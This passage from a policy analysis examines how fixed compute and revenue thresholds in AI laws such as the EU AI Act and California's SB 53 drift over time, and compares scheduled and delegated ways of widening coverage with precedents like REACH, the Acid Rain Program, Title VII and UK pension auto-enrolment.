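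The count above 10^26 may also have grown slowly because some developers changed how they improved their models. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts how this strengthened doubts about the value of ever larger training runs. GPT-5 then used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model, though the analysts expected GPT-6 to use more compute again. So for one generation, a leading company's g was below 1 while its products kept improving.

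In the EU, the number of models crossing the threshold has become a practical problem. The drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to a statement in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They warned that the threshold of 10^25, which captured a handful of models when the AI Act passed, might soon stop identifying the most advanced ones. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, tens more models were likely to cross it within months. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

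None of these figures is a count of companies, which the American state laws regulate. Kumar and Manning's totals also include models that their developers offer only outside the EU, such as in China. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, which would add to the number in scope.

### Measuring from the largest model

Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds that move with the frontier. Under these, the law would cover any new model within a set factor of the largest one so far. With a factor of ten, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models in scope each year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A factor of about three gives 6 to 8 models a year, and a factor of about 30 gives 20 to 24. The uncertainty is large. For the factor of ten, the 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35 models.

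A regulator could plan its staffing around a steady number like this. But a relative threshold keeps the number steady by no longer covering older levels of capability. If the largest run grows fivefold each year, another developer could repeat today's largest run in just over 1.4 years, and it would be less than a tenth the size of the largest run at that time. The developer's model would be exempt, even though it would be at least as capable as the one the law covers today.

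A threshold that rises with the frontier would be reasonable if the danger came mainly from being ahead of everyone else, for instance because new abilities surprise people or because society has had no time to prepare defences. It would be a mistake if the danger came from a particular ability, because a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon remains dangerous after a better model exists. Kumar and Manning leave open which kind of danger matters more. For the second kind, Barnett concludes that a compute threshold has to come down as training becomes more efficient. He is writing about a much stricter regime, an international ban on training above a certain size, but the same arithmetic applies to a law that requires audits.

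### Reaching the same ability with less training

Some techniques let a developer stay well below a training threshold. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, so the small model doesn't have to learn everything from raw data. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of the original language model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. At the same ratio, distilling a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would take 1.5 × 10^25, which is far below the American threshold but still above the EU's.

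DistilBERT is a smaller copy of a model that was itself small and had a narrow range of uses, so nobody should expect today's most advanced models to shrink as successfully. Most developers who distil models do it to make them cheaper to run, not to avoid a law. Whether distillation takes a model out of scope depends partly on what the law counts toward the threshold. If it counts only the smaller model's own training, a company could copy much of a covered model's ability and remain exempt. Counting the larger model's training as well would prevent this.

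A developer can also move computation from training to use. A model can work through a problem in many steps before answering, or attempt it hundreds of times and choose the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations if the model had to answer immediately, but only 10^24 if it could compute more at the time of use. That would put the model below both the American and the EU thresholds. The numbers are illustrative, but neither the EU's threshold nor the one in the former US executive order counts computation at the time of use. Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on staying under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, or expanding a trained model into a larger one.

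Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw this as a threat to the whole approach. Early in 2025, pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, seemed to be producing smaller gains, while models that reasoned at length were improving quickly. He argued that the EU's threshold might miss the real source of those models' abilities unless regulators interpreted "cumulative compute used for [its] training" very broadly. He also predicted that many more companies would reach the frontier once scale mattered less, but that depends on large training runs losing their advantage. Epoch AI's latest figures still show frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, so the leading developers evidently think large runs are worth paying for.

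The cost of extra computation at the time of use limits this route. A developer pays for training once but pays for long reasoning every time somebody asks a question, so a small company would struggle to offer it to millions of people. The cost matters less for a dangerous use that needs only a few good answers. Barnett points out that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on only a few. He adds that if dangerous levels of reasoning need far more chips than that, they may be possible only in large data centres, which governments can find more easily.

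The European Commission can bring some of these models into scope by designating them one at a time, but the American state laws give nobody that power.

### Revenue thresholds in fixed dollars

The revenue test drifts too, and the crossing formula applies to it with revenue in place of compute. A company with $50 million in revenue that triples its revenue every year passes $500 million after ln(10) ÷ ln(3), or 2.1 years. Successful AI companies have grown at least this fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025.

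Inflation also widens coverage, but far more slowly. At 3% a year, a $500 million threshold would be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, and half its original value after 23 years. Inflation hardly changes when a young AI company crosses the threshold. It matters more for an established firm with steady sales of $400 million, which could eventually become a large frontier developer without growing in real terms.

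Most duties in the state laws apply only to companies that pass both the compute test and the revenue test, so they begin when a company passes the later of the two. Suppose a laboratory trains models with 10^25 operations, increases that fivefold each year, and has $20 million in revenue that triples annually. It becomes a frontier developer after 1.4 years but a large frontier developer only after 2.9. For the year and a half in between, it has only the lighter duties. The main duties will therefore spread more slowly than forecasts of the number of models above 10^26 operations suggest.

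### Three older thresholds that stood still

Several older American laws also set thresholds that stayed fixed as prices or technology changed. In 1972, under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the Treasury set a threshold of $10,000, equivalent to about $75,000 in 2024, above which banks had to report cash transactions. Inflation pushed transactions by shops, restaurants and other ordinary businesses that handle a lot of cash above the threshold, and by 2023 financial institutions were filing more than 20 million reports a year.

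Congress made its first serious correction in 1994, after 22 years, because so many routine reports burdened banks and were of little use to investigators. It told the Treasury to exempt established business customers, aiming to cut reports by at least 30%, but left the threshold at $10,000, where it remained in 2025. Nobody voted for this widening of coverage, which easily passes the five-year test for durability. The case also shows that drift can fill a regulator's files with low-risk cases for decades.

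Merger control developed differently. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 made companies notify the government before large mergers and wait while officials reviewed them. The main threshold was $15 million, for deals between companies that were themselves large enough. Inflation and a boom in mergers then brought in many mid-sized deals, and notifications rose from about 1,500 in 1991 to about 4,900 in 2000. In December 2000, Congress raised the threshold to $50 million, roughly matching inflation since 1976, and linked it to the size of the economy starting in 2005. By 2002 notifications had fallen to about 1,200, partly because the boom had ended.

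The correction took 24 years, although the widening affected companies that crossed the old threshold only in the late 1990s for less than five. Businesses had complained about the cost and officials were short of time, but the agencies depended on the $45,000 filing fee, so a higher threshold would have cut their budgets. The reform addressed this by charging more for the largest deals. An AI regulator funded by fees from covered developers would have a similar reason to let its coverage grow.

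Export limits on powerful computers are the closest precedent for AI, because they were also measured in operations, though per second instead of in total. In the late 1990s, American companies had to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second to countries such as China and Russia. Chips improved so quickly that ordinary products soon exceeded the limit. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded it when it went on sale in 1999, and Apple advertised this.

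Pressure from computer makers led the government to correct the threshold much faster than in banking or mergers. It announced five increases between July 1999 and January 2002, which raised the limit to 190,000, almost a hundred times its old level. The process was still slow by the industry's standards, because under a 1997 law an increase could not take effect until 180 days after the president notified Congress. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000. Almost all the coverage that drift had added lasted less than five years.

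Raising the limit helped Apple and its competitors, but it did not stop buyers from linking many permitted machines into a cluster more powerful than any single computer the rules restricted. Each increase let them build a more powerful cluster. The companies whose machines exceeded the old limit had good reason to lobby for a higher one, while nobody in the industry gained from restricting clusters of permitted machines. In 2006 the government changed how it measured performance, but a limit on individual machines still could not stop a buyer from connecting several of them.

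## Widening steps written into the original law

If the threshold stays fixed, coverage widens only as fast as the industry grows. A legislature that wants more control can write later steps into the original law, each with a date and a lower threshold. On each date, the duties apply to the next group of companies without another vote. Extending California's frontier law to smaller developers would take a new bill, but if the law had scheduled that extension, opponents would have to pass a bill to stop it.

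Scheduling wider coverage in the original law can make it much more likely to happen. As a rough illustration, suppose a bill has to clear four stages, such as a committee and a full vote in each of two chambers, and has a 60% chance at each. Its chance of passing is 0.6^4, or about 13%. Coverage then has about a 13% chance of growing that year if widening requires a bill, but about an 87% chance if the widening is already scheduled and stopping it requires a bill with the same odds.

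The advantage shrinks over a long schedule, because opponents can try again every year. At those odds, a step has a 66% chance of surviving three attempts but only a 25% chance of surviving ten. The advantage also shrinks if a minister can postpone the step by regulation, because opponents then have only one stage to clear and, with the same 60% chance, would probably win at the first attempt. Real attempts are not independent, and opponents often don't try, but the legal form of the dates seems to matter in the cases below.

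A schedule also takes more preparation than a single threshold. Lawmakers need to know roughly who the later entrants will be to judge the burden they are imposing. The entrants need time to hire staff, buy equipment or collect data. The regulator's workload may multiply within months, so the regulator has to grow or ask less of each newcomer. Two American and two European programmes met these conditions to very different degrees, and all four completed their schedules.

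### Power plants

The US Acid Rain Program limits the sulphur dioxide that power plants emit. Congress created it in 1990 to cut annual emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. The government issues a limited number of allowances, each covering one ton, and power companies can trade them.

Congress could list the first units individually because the plants already existed. A table in the statute lists 261 generating units, according to *The Effects of Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments* (1997), a report by the federal energy statistics agency, EIA. EPA, the environmental agency that runs the programme, counts 263 units at 110 mostly coal-burning plants at the start of the first phase in 1995. Another 182 units joined as substitutes or compensation for units on the list, bringing the total to 445.

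The second phase began on schedule on 1 January 2000, nine years after the law passed. It added smaller units burning coal, oil or gas, which raised the number of units covered above 2,000. Existing units were exempt if they served generators of 25 megawatts or less, but the second phase covered all new utility units.

Simpler rules helped the regulator handle the widening. EPA's *1999 Compliance Report* explains that several complicated options from the first phase ended in 2000, and from then on a unit only had to hold enough allowances to cover its emissions. State and local authorities also took over the permits. The widening easily passes the five-year test, because EPA's *Progress Report*, which covers events up to 2024, still gives the 25-megawatt threshold.

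### Employers and discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work on grounds such as race and sex. It took effect in July 1965 for employers with at least 100 employees. The threshold fell every year, to 75, 50 and 25 in 1968, so the smallest employers it covered had four years' notice.

The regulator was not ready even for the first group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission opened with about 100 staff, many of them on loan, and a budget of $2.25 million, according to its own history, *Milestones*. It expected around 2,000 complaints in its first year and received 8,852, according to *Title VII Turns 60*, by the staffing company FrankCrum. A backlog began at once, but the threshold kept falling on schedule.

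Congress needed a new statute to widen the law further. In 1972 it passed one that lowered the threshold to 15 employees, where it remains, and gave the agency power to sue employers, according to EEOC's *The 1970s*. A House committee had wanted a threshold of eight, but some senators worried about small businesses. The statute also ended the exemption for state and local governments, which EEOC says immediately extended coverage to 10 million more employees.

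### Chemicals in the EU

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies to register the substances they make or import and supply data on their dangers. Food Packaging Forum (2018) describes its principle as "no data, no market", meaning a company can't lawfully sell a substance it should have registered but hasn't.

Article 23 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) phases in registration duties through a temporary exemption for substances that were already on the market. The duties "shall not apply until" a date that depends mainly on how many tonnes a company makes or imports in a year.

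| Exemption ended | Yearly tonnage per company | Substances registered | Registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2010 | 1,000 or more; 100 if very toxic to aquatic life; 1 if it can cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm | About 3,400 | About 20,000 |
| 1 June 2013 | 100 or more | About 3,000 | About 9,000 |
| 1 June 2018 | 1 or more | 10,708 | 32,515 |

The 2010 and 2013 figures come from Viñas (2018), *2018 registration deadline*, a presentation by an official at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The 2018 figures come from ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) and include only files that were complete by the end of August 2018. About 7,500 of the 10,708 substances had no earlier registration.

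The last step was the hardest because it covered products that companies sell in tiny amounts. Many small firms feared that registering such a substance would cost more than it was worth, according to ICIS's *EU regulator pleads again for chemical firms to ‘proactively’ engage* (2017). In December 2017 a group of EU officials and industry associations recommended letting small firms pay in instalments and looking for ways to excuse them from some data requirements, as Mondaq's *EU institutions and industry associations recommend actions to help SME registrants* describes. The deadline did not move, but ECHA accepted 576 applications from companies in exceptional difficulty, nearly all because their test data were not ready.

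By then companies had registered 21,551 substances, against an original projection of 30,000, according to ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018). The projection may have been too high. Braunschweiler (2018), in *Registration post 2018*, another ECHA presentation, pointed out that the US market has a similar number of substances. But an association of small businesses worried that some firms had not registered when they should have, Food Packaging Forum reported. Recent inspections suggest that evasion is common, at least among imports. One in three substances in the imported mixtures that inspectors checked lacked the required registration, according to the Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026).

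Lawmakers treated polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, differently. Article 138 of *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* lets the European Commission propose registering some of them once it has a "practicable and cost-efficient way" to choose which, and has reported on the risks, but it sets no date for this. The same article sets dates for several reviews, including one by June 2019 on whether to require safety assessments for substances below ten tonnes, but the Commission does not have to propose any changes after them.

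The European Commission (2018) included a review of polymer registration in its second report on REACH. In 2020 it announced a general revision of the law, then postponed the proposal several times. A scrutiny board rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall said there would be no proposal, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (National Law Review, 2026). Polymer registration still did not appear to be under consideration in autumn 2026, according to *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (National Law Review, 2026).

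### Workplace pensions in Britain

In 2012 Britain began requiring employers to enrol eligible workers in a pension and pay into it, unless the worker opts out. Employers with at least 250 staff joined between October 2012 and February 2014, and those with 50 to 249 between April 2014 and April 2015, according to The Pensions Regulator's *Automatic enrolment Commentary and analysis* (2017). Smaller employers followed from June 2015, and the last of the recently founded businesses joined in February 2018.

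The government had planned to finish sooner. In November 2011 it gave small businesses an extra year because of the "tough economic environment", the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Some medium-sized employers also got up to nine more months, but the dates for large employers did not change. Ministers expected the changes to reduce the share of eligible workers enrolled before the 2015 election from about 75% to 70%, according to a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2012). Large employers have so many of the workers that a delay for small ones reduces coverage only slightly.

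Payroll tax records gave the regulator a nearly complete list of the employers the law would later cover. It normally wrote to employers 12 months before their start date. When its research found that many small employers didn't know when they had to be ready, it wrote to more than 1.5 million addresses, according to *Auto-enrolment*, a notice from the accountancy body ICAEW.

By the end of March 2018, 1.1 million employers had declared that they complied with automatic enrolment, up from half a million a year earlier, and more than 9.5 million workers had joined a pension through it (The Pensions Regulator, *Automatic enrolment commentary and analysis*, 2018). In 2012 slightly more than 40% of the private-sector employees who qualified were in a workplace pension, but by 2024 the share had reached 89%, according to the consumer group Which? in *Are you making the most of your workplace pension?*

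Two further extensions are still waiting. In 2017 a government review promised that by the mid-2020s, enrolment would start at age 18 instead of 22 and contributions would count from the first pound of earnings. (Strictly, the second change adds to a duty and leaves the same employers covered.) An Act of 2023 gave ministers power to make both changes, but no deadline. Five months later the required consultation had not appeared, according to Vahey (2024), in *When will workplace pension age and earnings reforms kick in?*

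Neither change had happened by late 2026. In an October answer published as UK Parliament's *Workplace Pensions* (2026), a minister confirmed that the minimum age was still 22. Contributions are still compulsory only on earnings above £6,240 a year, a limit the government froze for 2026/27, according to ACCA's *Automatic enrolment thresholds frozen for 2026/27* (2025). In November Alan Milburn recommended in his review of youth unemployment that the age stay at 22, and that the earnings limit stay for workers under 25, until at least 2031. He argued that the extra cost would make it harder for employers to create jobs for young people, according to Professional Pensions' *Milburn report says AE age should not fall to 18 until 2031* (2026). A separate Pensions Commission is considering both changes and will report in early 2027.

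### Why these schedules held

In REACH and British pensions, the dated steps took effect and the undated extensions did not. The comparison is useful because the regulator and much of the industry stayed the same. But lawmakers tend to set dates for the steps they already agree on and leave the difficult ones for later. The EU left polymer registration open partly because it had no practical way to decide which polymers to register. Setting a date in the 2006 law would not have provided a method, though it might have made the Commission look harder for one.

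Four completed schedules also do not establish a success rate. The EU cut later waves of companies from its sustainability reporting rules, and Britain has postponed deadlines under its own version of REACH. After leaving the EU, Britain kept the tonnage-based order and gave companies until 2023, 2025 or 2027 to submit full data on substances they had already registered with the EU. In 2023 the government moved each deadline back by three years, according to CIRS Group's *UK REACH transitional registration deadline extension regulation officially published* (2026). In 2026 it moved them again, to October 2029, 2030 and 2031. A House of Commons committee approved the latest delay in 18 minutes, with support from both main opposition parties, according to Hansard's *Draft REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026).

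Cost was the government's main reason. It estimated that industry would have to spend £2 billion to obtain the data, usually from former partners in the EU, and it is designing a replacement system meant to cut this by about 70%. Cost may also explain why the second phase of the Acid Rain Program went ahead. In 1995 the units in the first phase emitted almost 40% less than the rules allowed, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program*, so complying was easier than the limits implied. Opponents of the second phase would have found it hard to argue that the first had been ruinous.

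The EU's own deadlines are harder to explain this way, because small chemical firms expected high costs there too. One difference is that EU registration produced information that authorities often lacked, while British companies would mostly have paid to submit data that the EU already held. One MP told the committee that most of the substances already had well-understood safety measures. So a costly step may still take effect if people can see what it adds.

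There is only weak evidence for another possible explanation, that companies already covered want their competitors to face the same duties. Large British employers kept their pension dates in 2012 while smaller rivals got extra time, which would have been hard to arrange if demands for equal treatment were driving the schedule. Most American power companies in the 1990s had regional monopolies and seldom competed directly.

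The REACH statistics suggest a simpler reason for the lack of resistance. Of the 5,314 companies with completed registrations at the 2018 deadline, 3,962 were large, and they filed 84% of the registrations. The last step therefore applied mainly to minor products of large companies, many of which had probably registered substances before. It greatly increased the number of substances covered but increased the number of companies less. If an AI law were extended to smaller models, many of them might similarly belong to developers it already covered.

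Enforcement and public money clearly helped in pensions. The regulator could move from warning letters to fines and prosecution, and its report for the year to March 2017 lists 2,527 escalating penalty notices. Millions of workers benefited from employer contributions and tax relief. In 2015 the National Audit Office found that compliance was higher than expected, according to Lister's *When it comes to auto-enrolment, size doesn’t matter!* But most employers that had joined by then were large or medium-sized.

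Title VII shows that a schedule can hold even when enforcement is weak. Throughout the three reductions in the threshold, the agency could investigate complaints and try to broker settlements, but it could not sue employers. This weakness may have protected the schedule, since small employers had less reason to fight a law that was rarely enforced against them. If so, the threshold of 25 employees is poor evidence of how many workplaces had changed their behaviour by 1968.

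The legal form of the dates fits the cases better than any of these explanations. Congress wrote the dates for the Acid Rain Program and Title VII into statutes, and the EU put the REACH dates in the main text of the law, which takes a full legislative procedure to amend. None of those dates moved. British ministers could change the pension dates by regulation, and did so when the economy was weak. They have also postponed the British chemicals deadlines three times, according to the minister quoted in Westminster Brief's *REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026), most recently under a power in the Environment Act 2021. Five cases are very few, and both of the schedules that slipped were British, but the pattern is consistent with opponents finding a regulation easier to change than a statute.

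### What the AI laws schedule

Most dates in AI laws, including the two in Illinois, delay duties or add new ones. The closest to a scheduled widening is the EU's August 2027 deadline for general-purpose models already on the market. It ends an exemption for existing products on a fixed date, as Article 23 of REACH does, but it extends the law to older models rather than smaller developers. California's yearly review of its frontier law is closer to the EU's arrangement for polymers, because the advice is due on a schedule but the Legislature can ignore it.

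A legislature could schedule a lower compute threshold, but it would know much less about the developers it would newly cover than Congress knew about power plants in 1990, because some of the developers that will train large models in 2029 don't exist yet. The effect would also depend heavily on the date. On Kumar and Manning's central forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations at the end of 2025 would have increased the number of models above it more than sixfold, from 7 to 45. The same change at the end of 2028 would only about double the number, from 81 to 165, though the 90% interval for the 165 runs from 103 to 306. A lower revenue threshold would be easier to plan for, because tax records show which companies are just below it, much as payroll records did for pensions.

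Uncertainty on this scale need not rule out a schedule. For the 2018 deadline, ECHA expected files on up to 25,000 substances but received them for fewer than half that number, so it had less work than it had prepared for. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had the opposite problem when it received more than four times as many complaints as it expected. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff could face the same problem if a scheduled step brought in 300 models when it had planned for 100.

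## Widening left to an agency or official

A legislature that can't predict how many developers a future threshold will cover can let an agency, a minister or the European Commission set it later. This approach, delegated widening, allows the scope to change without a new statute. An AI regulator that has spent two years reading safety frameworks and incident reports ought to know more than a parliament about which models are dangerous. It can also act in a year when the legislature is busy with a budget or an election.

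The change usually has to pass through six steps, and it can fail at any of them:

1. The legislature gives an agency the power to change the scope, or a duty to review it. If the wording is vague, a court may later rule that the agency never had the power.
2. The agency gathers evidence. Companies outside the law's scope usually don't have to report anything, so the agency knows least about the ones it might add.
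3. It publishes a proposal. Many changes never get this far, because the staff have more urgent work or the agency's leaders don't want a fight.
4. Companies, other parts of government and the public object.
5. The agency makes a final decision, sometimes under new leaders who don't want what their predecessors proposed.
6. Companies sue, and a court may suspend or cancel the change.

Most powers of this kind let an agency narrow coverage as well as widen it, for example by raising a threshold rather than lowering it. Delegation therefore makes coverage easier to change but not necessarily more likely to grow.

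### The EU's power over its threshold

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act is the clearest delegated power in the current AI laws. In the version on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations "when necessary" to keep it in line with the state of the art. A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission changes part of an EU law, using a power that the law gives it. Pinsent Masons reads the provision as a statutory duty, and the Commission's *General FAQ* also says that the Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary. In another set of answers, the Commission adds that it could introduce further thresholds alongside the existing one.

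As Ansari notes, the Act contains no formula for the adjustment. It also sets no deadline for it, which makes the duty hard to enforce. EU courts have enforced a similar duty that had a deadline. A 2012 law on pest-control products required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission still did not adopt the criteria until 2017. A government that sued over the AI threshold would first have to prove that a change had become "necessary".

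If the Commission does act, it consults experts from the member states and adopts the new number itself. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the change by objecting, but neither has to vote in favour. This is much easier than passing a law, for which both would have to agree on a text.

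Most of the pressure since 2025 has been for a higher threshold, which would cover fewer models. France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut it. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

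Four outside experts engaged by the Commission's research centre made the most detailed argument for a change. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They thought a threshold of 10^25 would soon cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also thought a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

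Erben and colleagues accept that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but see two reasons to raise it: society may learn to defend itself against a given ability, and the regulator may be unable to examine all the models it covers. Like Kumar and Manning, they leave open whether the aim is to follow the most advanced models or to cover every model with a given ability.

The Act's wording favours the first aim. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. If the Commission followed that definition closely, it would use its power mainly to stop coverage from growing. On Kumar and Manning's central forecast, raising the threshold to 10^26 at the end of 2026 would exclude more than two-thirds of the models above 10^25.

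Erben and colleagues also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size. A tenth of Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 operations would be 5 × 10^25, which is five times the current threshold but half the number they recommend. So even people who agree that the threshold should follow the most advanced models could disagree about where to put it.

The Commission has had the evidence since 2025 but has not settled on a proposal. In February 2026 an internal note listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) said a delegated act was tentatively scheduled for that year. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to one, although experts and governments had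 urged it to update the threshold.

No change had followed by late November. The EU amended other parts of the Act in July, but the Service Desk's text of Article 51 still gives 10^25. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not list the threshold among the items from the 18 November meeting of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate on the Act. By then the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so it was probably an awkward time to release other developers from their duties. Drift therefore continues to widen the EU's coverage because the official who could stop it hasn't decided to.

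### Designating one model at a time

When the Commission designates a single model below the threshold, it uses criteria in an annex to the Act. These include the model's size, benchmark performance, number of users, and whether it works with unusual kinds of data such as biological sequences.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins. Its developer trained it with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because of the kind of data it takes in and produces. No feasible compute threshold would cover ESM3 neatly, because lowering the number to 10^24 would also bring in many ordinary language models.

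Designation takes more work than counting operations. Developers whose models used more than 10^25 operations in training have to notify the Commission within two weeks. Developers below that threshold have to notify it only if their model has high-impact capabilities by some other measure. Few will want to conclude that it does, so the Commission's staff must find such models themselves. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a designated developer ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. Each request must give new and detailed reasons, but the Commission could still face close to 40 requests a year if it designated 20 models.

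The procedure for disputing the compute threshold is tougher on developers than designation by the Commission, which imposes no duties until the Commission decides. A developer may argue that a model above 10^25 poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold until the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the argument. The developer therefore gains nothing by prolonging the dispute.

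Caputo predicted that the compute figure would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a definite answer. The Commission's choices since then support his prediction. It can amend the criteria for designation by delegated act, but *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that its February 2026 note listed them as lower-priority work. It was unclear whether this ruled out action that year. The top priority, procedures for evaluating models and fining developers, became law in 2026 through a Commission regulation. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) had already described the Commission as under-resourced for classifying models, and the Commission had to enforce the duties of companies already in scope before it could look for more.

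### California's yearly recommendations

Only the California Legislature can change the scope of SB 53. Legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general update the definitions by regulation, and instead required the state's Department of Technology to make recommendations.

The first report is due by 1 January 2027, with another every year after that. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to take five things into account:

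- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law;
- the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies;
- how early a company can tell whether the law will apply to it, preferably before training starts;
- how simple this is to work out;
- whether outsiders can check the answer.

The last three favour staying with a count of operations rather than switching to a test of what a model can do. The first has more force than the others because, if federal law defines a frontier developer, the department's recommendations must follow that definition as far as the purposes of the California law allow. The department could therefore recommend a narrower scope because Congress chose one.

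Its instructions don't favour expansion either. The definitions are supposed to apply to models and developers "at the frontier", and the strictest tier to "well-resourced" developers. As the largest models grow, a faithful reading would suggest raising the compute threshold. It would be hard to reconcile this wording with a recommendation to include a 40-person company whose model is two years behind the best, however dangerous that model was.

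The California Department of Technology collected public comments until the end of May 2026 and plans to share them along with the commenters' names. In August, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The register lists due dates up to 2039, so the Legislature will have many chances to decide whether to act on the advice.

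### A covered class chosen by one official

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 delegates more than either of these laws. It sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models without defining them by compute. According to Mondaq, it leaves the decision about which models are covered to the director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The regime gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

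This arrangement removes most of the six steps. The director can add a class of models without publishing a proposal or waiting for objections. Companies would also find it hard to sue over a request they are formally free to refuse. But the director can narrow the scope just as easily, and outsiders may not notice either change. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

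The order creates no legal duties, so expanding it would not widen a mandatory regime. Companies may have felt less free than that suggests, however. The same month, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The department acted under existing powers and needed no threshold.

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another, and President Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months. Issued in October 2023, it required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace this provisional threshold with its own definition and keep that up to date. The department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The three state laws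 still use the provisional threshold.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best American example of successful widening by an agency is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of how much of each listed chemical industrial sites release into the air, water and land. Congress created it in 1986, after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It first covered manufacturers with at least ten employees that handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Congress gave EPA explicit power to add chemicals and industries, subject to criteria in the statute.

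EPA used both powers. In 1994 it added 286 chemicals and groups of chemicals, nearly doubling the list. Manufacturers sued, and in 1997 a federal appeals court upheld most of the additions. That year EPA added seven industries, including metal mining, coal mining and power plants that burn coal or oil. These industries first reported for 1998, when they accounted for about two-thirds of all releases in the inventory. Metal mines alone accounted for almost half. The original scope had therefore left out most of the releases the inventory could have measured. Mining companies later won a ruling that let them omit some chemicals in waste rock, but they still had to report the rest.

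In 1996 EPA suggested making companies report how much of each chemical they used as well as how much they released. Industry objected strongly, and the agency never formally proposed it. The failure shows that the same agency, in the same years, could still fail at the third step, but it doesn't count against the widening, because the change would have added a duty for existing participants.

In December 2006, under a different president, EPA cut back the programme by letting more sites use a short form that omitted quantities. The yearly waste limit for using the form rose from 500 pounds of a chemical to 5,000, of which up to 2,000 could be releases into the environment. The same sites still had to file, so the change reduced detail but not coverage. A dozen states sued. In March 2009, Congress cancelled the change through a clause in a spending law, and EPA restored the old rules.

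The industries that joined in 1998 still report more than 25 years later, which meets the five-year test. EPA still uses the power, but slowly. Environmental groups asked it in 2012 to add oil and gas extraction, and in 2021 EPA added one part of the industry, natural gas processing plants.

### A list of dangerous chemicals that hardly changed

In a 1990 statute, Congress gave the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) a similar power over dangerous chemicals in the workplace, with a very different result. OSHA's 1992 rules on process safety management require plants to analyse how a serious fire, explosion or toxic leak could happen and to prevent it. The rules apply to sites with large amounts of flammable material or of any of 137 listed chemicals. OSHA may add a substance to the list when it finds that an accidental release could kill or seriously injure workers.

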